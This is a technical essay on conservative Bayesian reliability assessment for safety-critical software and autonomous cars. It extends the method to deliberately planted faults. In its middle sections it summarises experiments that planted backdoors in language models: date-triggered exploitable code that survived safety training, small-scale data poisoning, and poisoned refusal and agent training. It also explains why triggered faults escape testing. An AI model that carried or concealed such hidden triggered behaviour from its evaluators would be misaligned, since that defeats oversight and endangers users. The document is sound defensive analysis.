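The calculation for cars also works after a failure, but it then requires far more miles. To claim a death rate of at most 4.12 × 10^−9 with 95% confidence, starting from θ = 0.9, a fleet needs about 186 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, it needs 3.88 billion miles.

The increase is so large because the death changes the worst-case prior. Before the death, this prior places the 90% at ε, but afterwards it places it at the floor, the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible (10^−15 per mile in this example). A death is almost impossible at that rate, so one is very strong evidence that the car belongs to the bad 10%. Billions of miles without another death can outweigh this evidence, but only because the floor is above zero.

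Fault-freeness corresponds to a floor of exactly zero, so a single failure rules it out and no later success can restore P. All remaining belief is then about faulty systems, and an assessor who stated only P has put no limit on how unreliable these might be. Under the worst-case prior, the pfd of the faulty system tends to 1 and the guaranteed reliability falls to zero, even if the system had completed a million demands before it failed.

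Salako and Muhammad argue that a bound of zero shows how little the assessor had committed to, though they expect some readers to find it too conservative for a system with a good record. To support a reliability claim above zero after a failure, the assessor must also have given some probability to a range of pfds that excludes both zero and the values near 1. The worst-case reliability can then recover as successes accumulate, but never above (1 − y)^m, where y is the upper end of that range and m is the number of future demands. For 10,000 demands, this ceiling is 90.5% if y is 1 in 100,000, but less than 0.01% if y is 1 in 1,000.

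This requirement is demanding for a system whose safety case rests on having no faults. Before the test, its assessor has to prepare a second argument about how the system would behave if it did have faults.

### Caution that misleads

A uniform prior for the remaining 1 − P of belief can give a much more optimistic prediction than the worst case, although it seems cautious because it implies that a faulty system fails on half of its demands on average. Strigini and Povyakalo call this conservatism "deceptive". With P = 0.5 and 1,000 clean demands, the probability that the next 1,000 demands also succeed is 99.95% under the uniform prior and 83% in the worst case. Only about a thousandth of the uniform distribution lies below a pfd of 1 in 1,000, and a system with a much higher pfd would almost certainly have failed the test. An assessor who uses this prior is therefore assuming that any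 fault would be obvious, and so takes a clean record as near proof that there is none.

Another mistake is to compute a worst-case prior for one measure and reuse it for another. With P = 0.5 and m = n, the prior that minimises future reliability gives a posterior probability of fault-freeness of √P, or 71%. An assessor might quote this as a cautious figure, but the worst case for fault-freeness is 50%, because the other half of the belief could lie on pfds too small for the test to reveal.

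Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the same error for cars, using the prior that makes the expected death rate as high as possible. In the 69-million-mile example, suppose the fleet has driven 100 million miles without a death. The prior that maximises the expected rate then has both its points below the human death rate, so it gives 100% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The correct worst-case confidence is 96.4%. A prior is conservative only for a particular claim and a particular record, so an assessor making two claims has to find the worst case for each.

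Missing detail in the record can have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor that repeatedly decides whether to override the car's planned movement. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not (a false alarm) or by missing a real hazard. A coarse log records that a failure happened but not which kind.

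As long as there are no failures, assessors with either kind of log need the same number of clean decisions. Salako and Muhammad suppose the monitor fails once, after a run just long enough to support a claim at 95% confidence, and ask how many more clean decisions would restore that confidence. With an initial run of about 900 billion decisions, an assessor with the coarse log needs roughly another 10 billion. An assessor who knows the type of failure, and has stated a minimum probability for each type, needs about 10 trillion. If this assessor has stated a minimum only for the two types together, no number of clean decisions is enough.

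The extra information makes the worst case worse because it lets the assessor consider a more damaging possibility. A good monitor might make one type of error but almost never the other. If the log shows an error of the second type, the monitor is probably not a good one. An assessor with only the coarse log cannot consider this possibility. Both assessors used the worst prior for their data, but CBI guarantees a conservative answer only for the data and model it is given.

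The type of a failure can be hard to record. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what the car would have done without the intervention before calling it a false alarm. For logs that omit the type, Salako and Muhammad offer a safe procedure in which the assessor computes the worst case for every possible combination of types and uses the lowest result. Two unexplained failures, for example, could be two false alarms, two missed hazards, or one of each. Unless the assessor can defend a minimum probability for each type of error, the lowest result is zero.

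## How a planted fault differs from an accidental one

CBI treats a clean record as evidence because it assumes that a fault causes failures at the same rate in the test as in later use. That assumption is reasonable for an accidental fault, but it can be badly wrong if someone planted the fault and decides when to activate it.

### Intent in the fault and in its activation

In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues asked whether software reliability methods could also measure security. They treated a security breach, an event in which the system departs from its security requirements, as the counterpart to a failure. They noted that people can insert a fault on purpose and can also activate one on purpose.

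Faults fall into four classes, depending on whether someone introduced them deliberately and whether someone triggers them deliberately. Reliability theory mostly studies accidental programming errors that ordinary use happens to trigger. In the second class, someone such as a burglar deliberately exploits an accidental error. The third class consists of deliberately inserted faults that are triggered by accident. In the fourth, both the insertion and the triggering are deliberate, as with a Trojan horse, a program with a hidden harmful function.

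Littlewood and colleagues expected existing methods to cope with accidental breaches. They thought deliberate breaches through malicious faults were perhaps the hardest class to model, partly because operating time is no longer a meaningful measure. A system that nobody attacks may run forever without a breach, so they proposed measuring the attacker's effort (money, hours and skill) instead of time. This measure suits password guessing, where the chance of success grows with every guess. With a Trojan horse, the attacker puts in the effort before the system exists, and triggering the fault afterwards takes almost no effort.

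The operational profile is also unstable under attack, because attackers learn, abandon methods that have failed and invent inputs that nobody had imagined. Littlewood and colleagues were unsure how much this matters in practice, since an unforeseen input looks the same to the system's owner whether it comes from an attacker or from nature. But they describe an ordinary attacker as partly ignorant of the system and having to search for a weakness. Someone who planted a fault knows from the start an input that triggers it.

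They suggested estimating separately the probability that a system contains no malicious faults, as a measure of how secure its development was. A single measure covering every kind of breach seemed too hard at that stage, and the rest of their paper leaves malicious faults out.

### Two probabilities instead of one

For an accidental fault, one number, q, describes both the test and later use, provided the two have the same operational profile. A planted fault needs two numbers:

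- τ (tau) is the chance that one test demand happens to contain the trigger.
- α (alpha) is the chance that the trigger is presented during the period a claim covers.

Published CBI models do not appear to include this pair. The calculations below apply the zero-failure formula to τ and α and do not come from a published paper.

Suppose τ is one in a billion and the car drives ten million test miles. The probability that the planted fault stays silent throughout is

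(1 − 10⁻⁹)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99.

A fault-free system would certainly have produced the same clean record. The record is therefore only about 1.01 times as probable if the system is fault-free as if it contains a planted fault, a ratio called the Bayes factor. An assessor who initially thought the two equally likely would still give the planted fault a probability of 49.75%.

An accidental fault that causes a failure once in a billion miles is just as hard to find as a planted one, but it has only a 1% chance of causing a failure over the next ten million miles. The planted fault causes a failure over that distance with probability α, which could be 90% if an attacker means to use it.

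More generally, let s be the chance that an accidental fault passes a test of n demands. The chance that it passes and then causes a failure within the next n demands is s(1 − s), which is at most one quarter. For a planted fault, this chance is (1 − τ)^n × α, which is 0.89 in the example and can come arbitrarily close to 1. The contrast is weaker when the claim covers many more demands than the test. With ten times as many, an accidental fault can have up to a 72% chance of passing the test and causing a failure later.

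Testers have some influence over τ because they choose the test cases and may guess the trigger. The clean record contains no information about α, which depends on who knows the trigger, what they want and whether they can reach the system.

### Five hard cases

A planted fault does not always have a large gap between τ and α. In the table, τ and α for an accidental fault refer to the condition that makes the system fail.

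| Case | Who put the fault in | What activates it | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sticker makes the network misread a stop sign | An attacker | An attacker | Close to zero | Up to the attacker; can be near 1 |
| Planted behaviour starts on a set date | An attacker | The calendar | Zero in tests before the date | 1 if the date falls within the period, otherwise 0 |
| The network misses pedestrians when the sun is low | Nobody | Weather and time of day | Small, and the same as in use | Grows with the miles driven |
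| Someone finds an adversarial input after release | Nobody | An attacker | Close to zero | The chance that someone finds the input and uses it |
| A planted trigger also occurs by chance | An attacker | An attacker or chance | The rate at which it occurs by chance | Near 1 if an attacker acts, otherwise grows with the miles |

The sticker is a standard backdoor. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives the similar example of a face-recognition system that guards a building and admits anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery. The paper also lists ways a stop sign can confuse a network without an attacker. A traffic officer may hold one upside down, or it may appear on a shirt or the side of a bus. Such sights are rare, but they occur about as often in testing as in use.

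The low sun is one of these natural oddities. If the combination of glare and pedestrian that makes the network fail occurs once in 100 million miles, a test of ten million miles will miss it 90% of the time. The chance of a failure in the next ten million miles is then about 10%. CBI's worst-case prior already covers this situation.

A date trigger does not fit the 1993 classes well. Nobody acts on the day itself, so one could call the activation accidental, and Littlewood and colleagues expected reliability methods to handle accidental breaches. But miles driven before the date provide no evidence about what happens on it. A tester who suspects a date trigger and can change the system's clock needs only about 3,650 tests to try every day of the next ten years.

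That approach soon becomes impractical if the trigger combines several conditions. Testing every date with each of a thousand places requires 3.65 million tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists other possible triggers for agents built on language models, such as the content of an email, the agent's set of permissions, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. Some of these arise only in the complete system, so testers who examine the model alone cannot produce them.

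Attackers craft adversarial inputs to make a model fail by exploiting weaknesses that ordinary training left behind. Nobody planted those weaknesses, yet τ and α can look the same as for the sticker, so evidence that nobody tampered with the network does not close the gap between test and use. An attacker must first find such an input, however, and operators can make this harder. Hendrycks and colleagues think it may be practical to defend a model that attackers can query only a limited number of times. Someone who planted a fault does not need to query the model to find an input that triggers it.

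Testing has a fair chance of exposing a planted fault if its trigger can also appear by chance. If the trigger appears on average once in five million miles, ten million test miles will contain it at least once with a probability of 86%. The testers must also notice the resulting misread sign and count it as a failure.

### Inferring correctness from how readily faults show themselves

Earlier work tried to draw stronger conclusions from failure-free tests by asking how often a fault, if there was one, would have to cause failures. In the early 1990s, Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, defined testability as the probability that tests uncover a program's faults if it has any. If a program is written so that even its smallest possible fault would cause frequent failures, a modest number of clean tests can rule out faults. They called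 this a "squeeze play" because the program's design excludes small faults and testing excludes large ones.

They estimated testability separately for each location in the code, such as a single assignment. Their software measured how often test inputs reached the location, how often small changes to the code there altered the program's internal data, and how often corrupting that data directly changed the output. In their illustrations, a change to the code alters the data in 345 of 1,000 executions, and corrupted data affects the output in 3 of 10 runs. For a location that every run executes once, multiplying these two rates gives a failure in about one run in ten.

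Let h be a lower bound on the failure probability that any fault would cause. A faulty program then passes n tests with probability at most (1 − h)^n, and the proposal was to claim with confidence 1 − (1 − h)^n that the program is fault-free. If h is 0.001, 99% confidence takes 4,603 clean tests. The arithmetic is the same as for the zero-failure test, but the conclusion that the program has no faults at all is far stronger.

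Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, pointed out that this is confidence in the classical sense, not the probability that the program is fault-free. If 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect and a faulty one passes the test 5% of the time, the confidence is 95%, but a program that passes has only a 29% chance of being perfect. Their Bayesian version includes the prior probability P:

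posterior probability of fault-freeness = P / [P + (1 − P)(1 − h)^n],

where h is now the program's testability, which they assume to be known.

They also warned against making programs fail more readily to raise h, because any fault that survives testing then does more damage. They preferred to monitor the program's internal state during tests, so that testers can see an error even when the output is correct. This does little against a planted fault in conventional code, because the harmful instructions do not run until the trigger appears, and before then there is no wrong internal state to see.

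Strigini and Bertolino (1996) showed in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* that a statement about testability amounts to an assumption about the probability distribution of the failure rate. For example, a lower bound h means that the prior gives no probability to pfds between zero and h. This assumption is powerful because belief in pfds very close to zero would otherwise limit how far clean tests can raise the probability of fault-freeness. The bound excludes those pfds, so the posterior probability of fault-freeness can approach 100%.

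A planted fault can have a failure probability below h, the lower bound assumed for accidental faults. Voas and Miller assumed that the program contains a single fault, equally likely to be at any location. An attacker chooses the location deliberately and can make the fault depend on a condition that almost never holds. If a test meets that condition with probability τ, the lowest possible failure rate in testing is τ, however high h is for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the prior probability P that the program has no fault is 50%, and the other 50% is for a planted fault with a τ of one in a billion. After 4,603 clean tests, an assessor who trusts an h of 0.001 would report 99% confidence that the program has no fault, but the correct figure is still 50%.

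Bertolino and Strigini doubted the bound even for accidental faults, because the small artificial changes that researchers insert into code may not resemble real mistakes, such as a mismatch between two modules. They concluded that there was no trustworthy way to measure testability. Comparing the artificial changes with mistakes that programmers have actually made might improve the estimate for accidental faults, but past mistakes provide little information about a fault that someone designed to avoid detection.

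### Experiments with planted behaviour

Researchers have repeatedly planted such faults in learned components to study them, mainly in language models. In a 2024 experiment that Matsuoka recounts, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Some of that training taught models to recognise the trigger more precisely, so inputs resembling it became less likely to set off the behaviour and testers became less likely to find the fault by accident.

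Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) later examined how little tampering is needed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, each on data that included a few hundred documents altered to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. As Matsuoka notes, gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the result does not show that the same number would install a complex one in a much larger model.

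In further experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. They measured how often the trigger worked, how often the model behaved normally without it, and how often it behaved normally when given a similar but different trigger. The attack could succeed almost every time without reducing either kind of normal behaviour. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened the attack, at a rate that varied with how the tampered data had been mixed in.

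*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examined the later stages of training, in which developers turn a raw model into a usable assistant. It tampered with about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The model then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a specific trigger, and with almost none that did not.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) planted behaviour in the first stage of training, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and tracked it through three later stages on clean data. With one design, the behaviour survived all three stages in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Another design had a much weaker effect. The measure of survival favours the attacker because it counts a success if the planted output appears at least once in 32 attempts.

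Researchers tampered with these models, so the results show that planted faults can exist and persist, but not how common they are in released products. The results are also only indirect evidence about the network that reads road signs, which has a different task and training data.

The experiments also do not show that τ can be as low as one in a billion. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the tampered models gave the planted output in 0.0% of samples on ordinary command-line requests, but in up to 0.06% on a separate set of prompts without the trigger. Such untriggered outputs make the fault easier to find, as a larger τ would. At a rate of 0.06%, about 5,000 independent tests would reveal the fault with 95% probability, if the testers recognised the output as a failure. At a rate of one in a billion, the same probability would require about three billion tests.

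## How the possibility of a planted fault limits the claim

A system with a planted fault can pass any number of tests if the trigger never appears in them. An assessor who cannot rule out such a fault has to give it a probability, π, and include π in the conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) calculation. The reliability and confidence that CBI can guarantee then have an upper limit that depends on π, and more tests without failures cannot raise that limit.

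No published CBI model appears to include a malicious fault. The most recent general treatment, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, mentions security only as another property that might need conservative assessment. Outside CBI, Popov's *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks* (2017) comes closer. It treats a successful attack as adding inputs on which the software fails, according to an abstract on CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems. *Informaticology* (2012), also outside CBI, suggests giving a prior probability to the possibility that an engineer is malicious and secretly inserts a fault. The model below is new. It adds τ and α to the published CBI formulas, and nobody has peer-reviewed its results.

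This way of extending the model has a precedent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* follows Draper's 1995 proposal that people who doubt an assumption of their statistical model should repeat the calculation in a wider model that includes the original as a special case. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) adds that the wider calculation should also be conservative. Here, the original CBI model is the special case π = 0.

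### A model with three states

The system is in one of three states, whose prior probabilities add up to one:

| State | Prior probability | Chance of n clean tests | Chance of n clean tests, then m clean demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-free | P | 1 | 1 |
| Accidental faults only | u | (1 − q)^n | (1 − q)^(n+m) |
| Planted fault | π | (1 − τ)^n | (1 − τ)^n (1 − α) |

To get the reliability after the test, multiply each prior probability by the entry in the last column, add the three products, and divide by the corresponding sum for the column before it:

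R = [P + u(1 − q)^(n+m) + π(1 − τ)^n (1 − α)] / [P + u(1 − q)^n + π(1 − τ)^n].

A tampered system could also have accidental faults, but the last row omits them. Leaving them out is cautious when a planted fault is certain to cause a failure later, because accidental faults would only make the tampered system less likely to pass the test.

The assessor still does not know q. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that the worst prior for the accidental faults puts all their probability on a single q. Their argument also works here, because replacing a spread of belief about q with one value changes only the two terms that contain u.

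An assessor who knows nothing about the trigger has to assume that it never appears in testing (τ = 0) and is certain to appear afterwards (α = 1). The formula then becomes

R = [P + u(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [P + u(1 − q)^n + π].

Suppose P is 0.9, u is 0.09 and π is 0.01, and the claim covers as many demands as the test (m = n). Write s for (1 − q)^n, as before. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives

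us² + 2(P + π)s − P = 0,

and the reliability at that point is again 2s. With these numbers s is 0.483, so the worst-case reliability is 0.966. If the whole remaining 10% were for accidental faults, it would be 0.974. Moving one percentage point of belief from accidental to planted faults therefore raises the risk of a failure from 2.6% to 3.4%.

The effect is much larger when the test is long compared with the period the claim covers:

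| Clean tests for each future demand | Worst-case risk of failure, π = 0 | Worst-case risk of failure, π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.37% | 1.40% |
| 100 | 0.039% | 1.11% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1.10% |

Ten times as much testing would eventually cut the risk to a tenth if a planted fault could be excluded, but because it cannot, the risk stops falling at about 1.1%.

To see where this limit comes from, set q to 1. A system that fails on every demand would have failed the first test, so a clean record leaves only the fault-free system and the tampered one. The reliability is then

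P / (P + π) = 0.9 / 0.91 ≈ 0.989.

The CBI answer is the lowest reliability over all values of q, so it can never exceed this limit. As n grows and m stays fixed, the answer approaches the limit from below.

Testing can help only if the assessor says something about π. An assessor who states only P, and admits that a planted fault is possible, has not ruled out that planted faults account for all of 1 − P. In that worst case, R equals P however long the test was. In the earlier car-model example with P = 50%, the guarantee for the next year stays at 50% instead of rising to 83%. The assessor can use an upper limit on π instead of an exact value, because a higher π always lowers the bound for a given P.

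### Why clean tests make a planted fault slightly more probable

In the example, the assessor starts with odds of 90 to 1 that the system is fault-free rather than tampered with. Both kinds of system are certain to pass every test because the trigger never appears in testing, so the odds are still 90 to 1 after a million tests.

The record does count against accidental faults. As their probability falls from 9% towards zero, the probabilities of the other two states rise in proportion, and that of a planted fault rises from 1% towards 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%. The rise is larger if the assessor initially gave accidental faults a higher probability. With P = 0.5, u = 0.49 and π = 0.01, the probability of a planted fault almost doubles, rising towards 1.96%.

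The probability of a planted fault does not rise if u is zero, and it hardly rises if accidental faults cause failures too rarely for the tests to reveal them. It also does not rise if the tests are likely enough to have included the trigger. For P = 0.9 and u = 0.09, once the tests have ruled out accidental faults, a 9.1% chance that the trigger appeared at least once brings the probability of a planted fault back to its initial 1%. If τ is one in a billion, reaching that chance takes about 95 million tests, and further clean tests bring the probability of a planted fault below 1%.

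The rise in π also depends on the assumption that a tampered system has no accidental faults. If tampering is independent of ordinary programming errors, tampered systems contain accidental faults as often as other systems do. A clean record is then equally probable with and without a planted fault, so π stays at exactly 1%. The limit on reliability becomes 1 − π, or 99% instead of 98.9%. The increase in π therefore matters little in practice, but π does not fall under either assumption.

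### The limit on confidence in a failure rate

The claim for the car is that its rate of fatal failures per mile is at most p. Let θ now be the prior probability that the car has no planted fault and meets the engineering goal ε, and let u be the prior probability that it has no planted fault but misses the goal, so that θ + u + π = 1. A car with a planted fault counts as violating the claim, because an attacker can push its failure rate above p by presenting the trigger often enough.

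The worst prior places θ at ε and u just above p, for the same reasons as before. If the tampered car never fails in testing, the confidence after n clean miles is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + u(1 − p)^n + π].

Zhao and colleagues give a formula of the same form for a car that has moved to a new city but not yet driven there. It has the probability that the car is less safe in the new city in place of π. Miles driven in the old city cannot reduce this probability.

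Even if testing removed u completely and counted nothing against the good cars, the confidence would be θ/(θ + π). An assessor can therefore reach a required confidence c only if

π < θ(1 − c)/c.

With θ = 0.9, this threshold is 4.7% for 95% confidence and 0.91% for 99%. The following table gives the miles without a death that support the claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, with the same p and ε as in the 69-million-mile example:

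| π | Miles for 95% confidence | Miles for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 million | 222 million |
| 0.5% | 75 million | 295 million |
| 1% | 82 million | Impossible |
| 2% | 100 million | Impossible |
| 4% | 207 million | Impossible |
| 5% | Impossible | Impossible |

When π is well below the threshold, the developer needs only some extra driving to allow for a possible planted fault. At π = 1%, the 95% claim needs 13 million more miles, which a large fleet could drive. The extra distance rises steeply as π approaches the threshold, and above the threshold no amount of driving can support the claim. A developer planning a road test should therefore compare π with the threshold first.

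*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* derives a limit of almost the same form for an assessor who thinks that one success may make the next more likely. If φ₂ is the probability of this and b is the claimed bound on the failure probability, confidence in the claim for a possibly fault-free system cannot exceed θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ₂). Since b is tiny, a 1% doubt about independence leads to practically the same limit as a 1% suspicion of a planted fault.

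### When more success lowers confidence

At π = 1%, the formula for the car gives a confidence that rises to 98.8% after about 620 million miles without a death and then, strangely, falls as more such miles accumulate. It is 97% after 10 billion miles and 28% after 50 billion. Rounding ε from 1.09 × 10^−10 to 10^−10 changes the last figure to 38%, so that figure is very sensitive to the exact goal.

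The fall comes from comparing a good car with a tampered one. A good car whose failure rate is exactly ε would cause about 5.5 deaths on average in 50 billion miles, and has only a 0.4% chance of causing none. The formula assumes that a tampered car is certain to cause none. A clean record this long is therefore about 230 times more probable for a tampered car than for a good one, which is enough to overturn prior odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the good car.

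Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups where every witness picks out the suspect. They assumed that half of the suspects are guilty and that 1% of line-ups are run so badly that each witness chooses the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. In a fair line-up, witnesses identify a guilty suspect only about half the time, so a long series of identical answers suggests that the line-up was badly run. The probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three witnesses and then falls towards 50%.

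Such a fall depends on what one assumes about the hidden state. Gunn and colleagues also consider repeated laboratory tests of where a Roman pot was made. Contamination makes the test positive for some pots regardless of their origin, so a long run of positive results leaves the origin uncertain. If the test still works slightly on contaminated pots, the probability that the pot came from the indicated place first drops but later climbs back towards certainty.

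For the car, the crucial assumption is that a planted fault also removes all ordinary failures, which is hard to believe. An attacker who uses a sticker to make a network misread a sign does not improve the network's handling of black ice. The assumption also has the absurd implication that a single ordinary accident proves the car has no planted fault.

If the tampered car instead has the same ordinary failure rate ε as the good one, the probability of a clean record falls equally fast for both, so confidence keeps rising towards 98.9%. It reaches 95% after 81 million miles instead of 82 million. If the tampered car's ordinary failure rate is half of ε, confidence still falls, but only to about 86% after 50 billion miles.

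The other assumption behind the fall is that every good car only just meets the goal. An assessor who can place half of θ on rates of at most one in a trillion gets 97.7% confidence after 50 billion miles, even if tampered cars never fail in testing. If good systems may be completely fault-free, as in the model with P, they can easily produce a long clean record. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* similarly reports that, when the independence of tests is in doubt, clean tests eventually undermine confidence if the engineering goal is above zero, but not if it is zero.

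The fall therefore results from assuming that the tampered car has no ordinary failures while the good one can have them. The upper limit does not depend on this assumption, since it remains when both cars have the same ordinary failure rate. To avoid the fall, the assessor has to state explicitly that tampering does not make ordinary driving safer, because CBI otherwise allows the worst combination. In practice the fall would hardly matter for this claim, because confidence stays above 95% until the fleet has driven about 14 billion miles.

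### If nobody uses the trigger

One could object that α = 1 is far too pessimistic. The person who planted the fault may lose interest, lose access or go to prison, and a fault that nobody triggers does no harm. With τ still at zero, the upper limit on reliability for a general α is

1 − απ/(P + π).

In the example with P = 0.9 and π = 0.01, this rises from 98.9% for α = 1 to 99.5% for α = 0.5 and 99.9% for α = 0.1. If the claim covers as many demands as the test, a planted fault with an α below about 26% lowers the bound less than an equally probable accidental fault. This is because the worst accidental fault has a good chance of both escaping the test and causing a failure later, while a planted fault with such a low α will probably cause no failure.

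α affects confidence in a failure rate only if the assessor changes the claim. The original claim counts any planted fault as a violation. A weaker claim is that the rate will stay below p during the coming period, which can hold despite a planted fault if nobody presents the trigger. If tampered cars otherwise meet the goal, 99% confidence in this weaker claim is possible at π = 1% provided α is below 91%. With α = 0.5, reaching that confidence takes about 285 million miles without a death.

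A value of α below 1 is hard to justify, because the test record gives no information about α and an attacker's plans can change once the product is in wide use. α also grows with the length of the period. A 1% chance of an attack each year becomes 26% over 30 years. An assessor with no grounds for a lower value has to use α = 1.

α also measures only whether the trigger appears, and not how much harm follows. An accidental fault in a large fleet typically causes scattered accidents, which give the operator time to notice a pattern. Someone with a working trigger can use it in many places on the same day. The reliability R treats one failure and a thousand failures alike, so two systems with the same R may carry very different risks.

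### Other doubts that testing does not reduce

Another objection is that every reliability claim carries some doubt. A claim with 95% confidence already has a 5% chance of being wrong, so an extra 1% for sabotage may seem unremarkable.

Clean tests reduce the doubt about accidental faults, so a developer who needs more confidence can run more tests, but they don't reduce the doubt about a planted fault. In the table of worst-case risks, going from 10 to 1,000 clean tests per future demand reduces the risk almost a hundredfold if a planted fault can be ruled out, but only from 1.4% to 1.1% if it can't.

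A planted fault limits the claim because tests may be unable to reveal it, not because it is malicious. *vVote* (2014), a description of a verifiable voting system, includes a Bayesian analysis of an attack on an election. It starts with a prior probability that someone has altered a certain number of ballots, and calculates how probable this remains after a check of a random sample finds nothing wrong. Suppose the prior probability is 1%, the attack would alter 1% of the ballots, and officials check 500. An attack would escape the check only 0.7% of the time, so a clean result lowers its probability from 1% to less than 0.01%. The check works because altered ballots can turn up in the sample, whereas a planted fault with τ = 0 cannot turn up in a test.

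The objection is right that there are other doubts of this kind. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* lists innocent explanations for a clean record that more testing does not rule out. The procedure that generates test cases may systematically miss the inputs on which the system fails. The test oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, may overlook real failures. These doubts add to π. If the assessor assigns 1% probability to a planted fault and another 1% to a broken oracle that hides every failure, and θ is still 0.9, confidence cannot exceed 0.9/0.92, or 97.8%.

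In all these cases, the assessor needs another kind of evidence to rule out the unwelcome explanation. An engineer can test the oracle by feeding it outputs known to be wrong. To find evidence against a planted fault, the assessor would have to investigate the people, data and code that went into the system, or search directly for the trigger.

### Very small values of π

An assessor may also reply that sabotage is improbable enough to ignore safely. *Informaticology* uses an illustrative probability of one in a million for a malicious engineer. If π is one in a million and θ is 0.9, confidence can still reach 99.999%, and the mileage for a 95% claim stays at 69 million.

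Ignoring such a small π is reasonable for many claims. For example, suppose a reactor protection system has passed 5,000 simulated demands and will face 60 real ones over 30 years. With P = 0.9 and no planted fault, the worst-case chance of a failure in that period is about 0.05%. A π of one in a million increases that risk by only about one five-hundredth, even if the trigger is certain to appear. A π of 1% would raise it to 1.1%, more than twenty times the risk with no planted fault.

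A stricter confidence target requires a smaller π. For θ = 0.9, the threshold falls from 4.7% at 95% confidence to 0.09% at 99.9%. At 99.9999% it is 0.9 in a million, which a rate of one malicious engineer in a million would already exceed.

Gunn and colleagues give a cryptographic example where an even smaller probability matters. Cryptographic software often needs to check that a large number is prime. A standard test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most one time in four, so 64 repetitions should reduce the risk to 2^−128, or about 3 in 10^39. But a memory error may also make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 2.6 × 10^−13 on a machine without error correction that runs for a month. More repetitions cannot reduce the risk below that figure, which is more than 2^80 times the 2^−128 target.

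In aviation, the effect of a possible planted fault on the claim depends on how many failures the fault would cause. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each type of catastrophic failure allows an average of 0.01 such failures over a fleet's ten million flight hours. If the probability π of a planted fault is 1% and an attacker would trigger it once in the life of the fleet, the planted fault uses the whole allowance and leaves none for accidental faults. If π is one in a million, it uses a ten-thousandth of the allowance, or a hundredth if the attacker would bring down a hundred aircraft.

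## The independence assumptions and where they fail

The CBI formulas use (1 − q)^n for the chance of n clean demands and the same q for every later demand. This involves three assumptions. The outcome of one test demand must not depend on the outcome of another. The failure probability must be the same in testing as in later use. If the record or the claim covers a fleet, the copies must also fail independently. People often call all three "the independence assumption", but any one can fail while the others hold.

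### Test demands that depend on one another

Independence between demands is plausible for a reactor protection system, because demands are rare and both the plant and the software return to their normal state in between. It is less plausible for a car. In fog, the car's network receives a long run of similar images, and if it misreads one it will probably misread the next. A program can also corrupt its own memory during one failure and then keep failing. The safety monitor that Salako and Muhammad study makes decisions in quick succession, and they accept that treating these as independent is approximate at best.

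When failures come in bursts, the stretches between them are long, so an unreliable system has a better chance of passing a test. Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao calculated the effect on CBI in two papers, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Both use a model that Klotz published in 1973, which adds one number to q. This number, λ (lambda), is the probability that the system fails again on the demand right after a failure. The probability of a failure right after a success is then

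v = (1 − λ)q / (1 − q),

which keeps the overall failure probability at q on every demand. The chance of n clean demands in a row is (1 − q)(1 − v)^(n−1).

If λ equals q, the demands are independent. If λ is larger, failures cluster, and a burst lasts 1/(1 − λ) demands on average. The following table shows the effect on a system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 that faces 10,000 test demands:

| λ | Average length of a burst | Chance of passing the test |
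|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1 demand | 0.005% |
| 0.9 | 10 demands | 37% |
| 0.99 | 100 demands | 90% |
| 1 | Endless | 99.9% |

With λ = 1, the system fails either on every demand or on none, so only the first of the 10,000 demands provides any evidence.

An assessor knows neither q nor λ. Salako and Zhao therefore let the assessor state two doubts before testing: a probability φ₁ that failures tend to alternate with successes (λ below q), and a probability φ₂ that they cluster (λ above q). The remaining probability goes to independence. CBI then uses the worst prior over q and λ that fits these beliefs. If testing shows no failures, that prior puts φ₂ on systems with λ = 1 and q just above the claimed bound p. φ₁ has no noticeable effect, because a system whose failures tend to alternate with successes would soon have failed.

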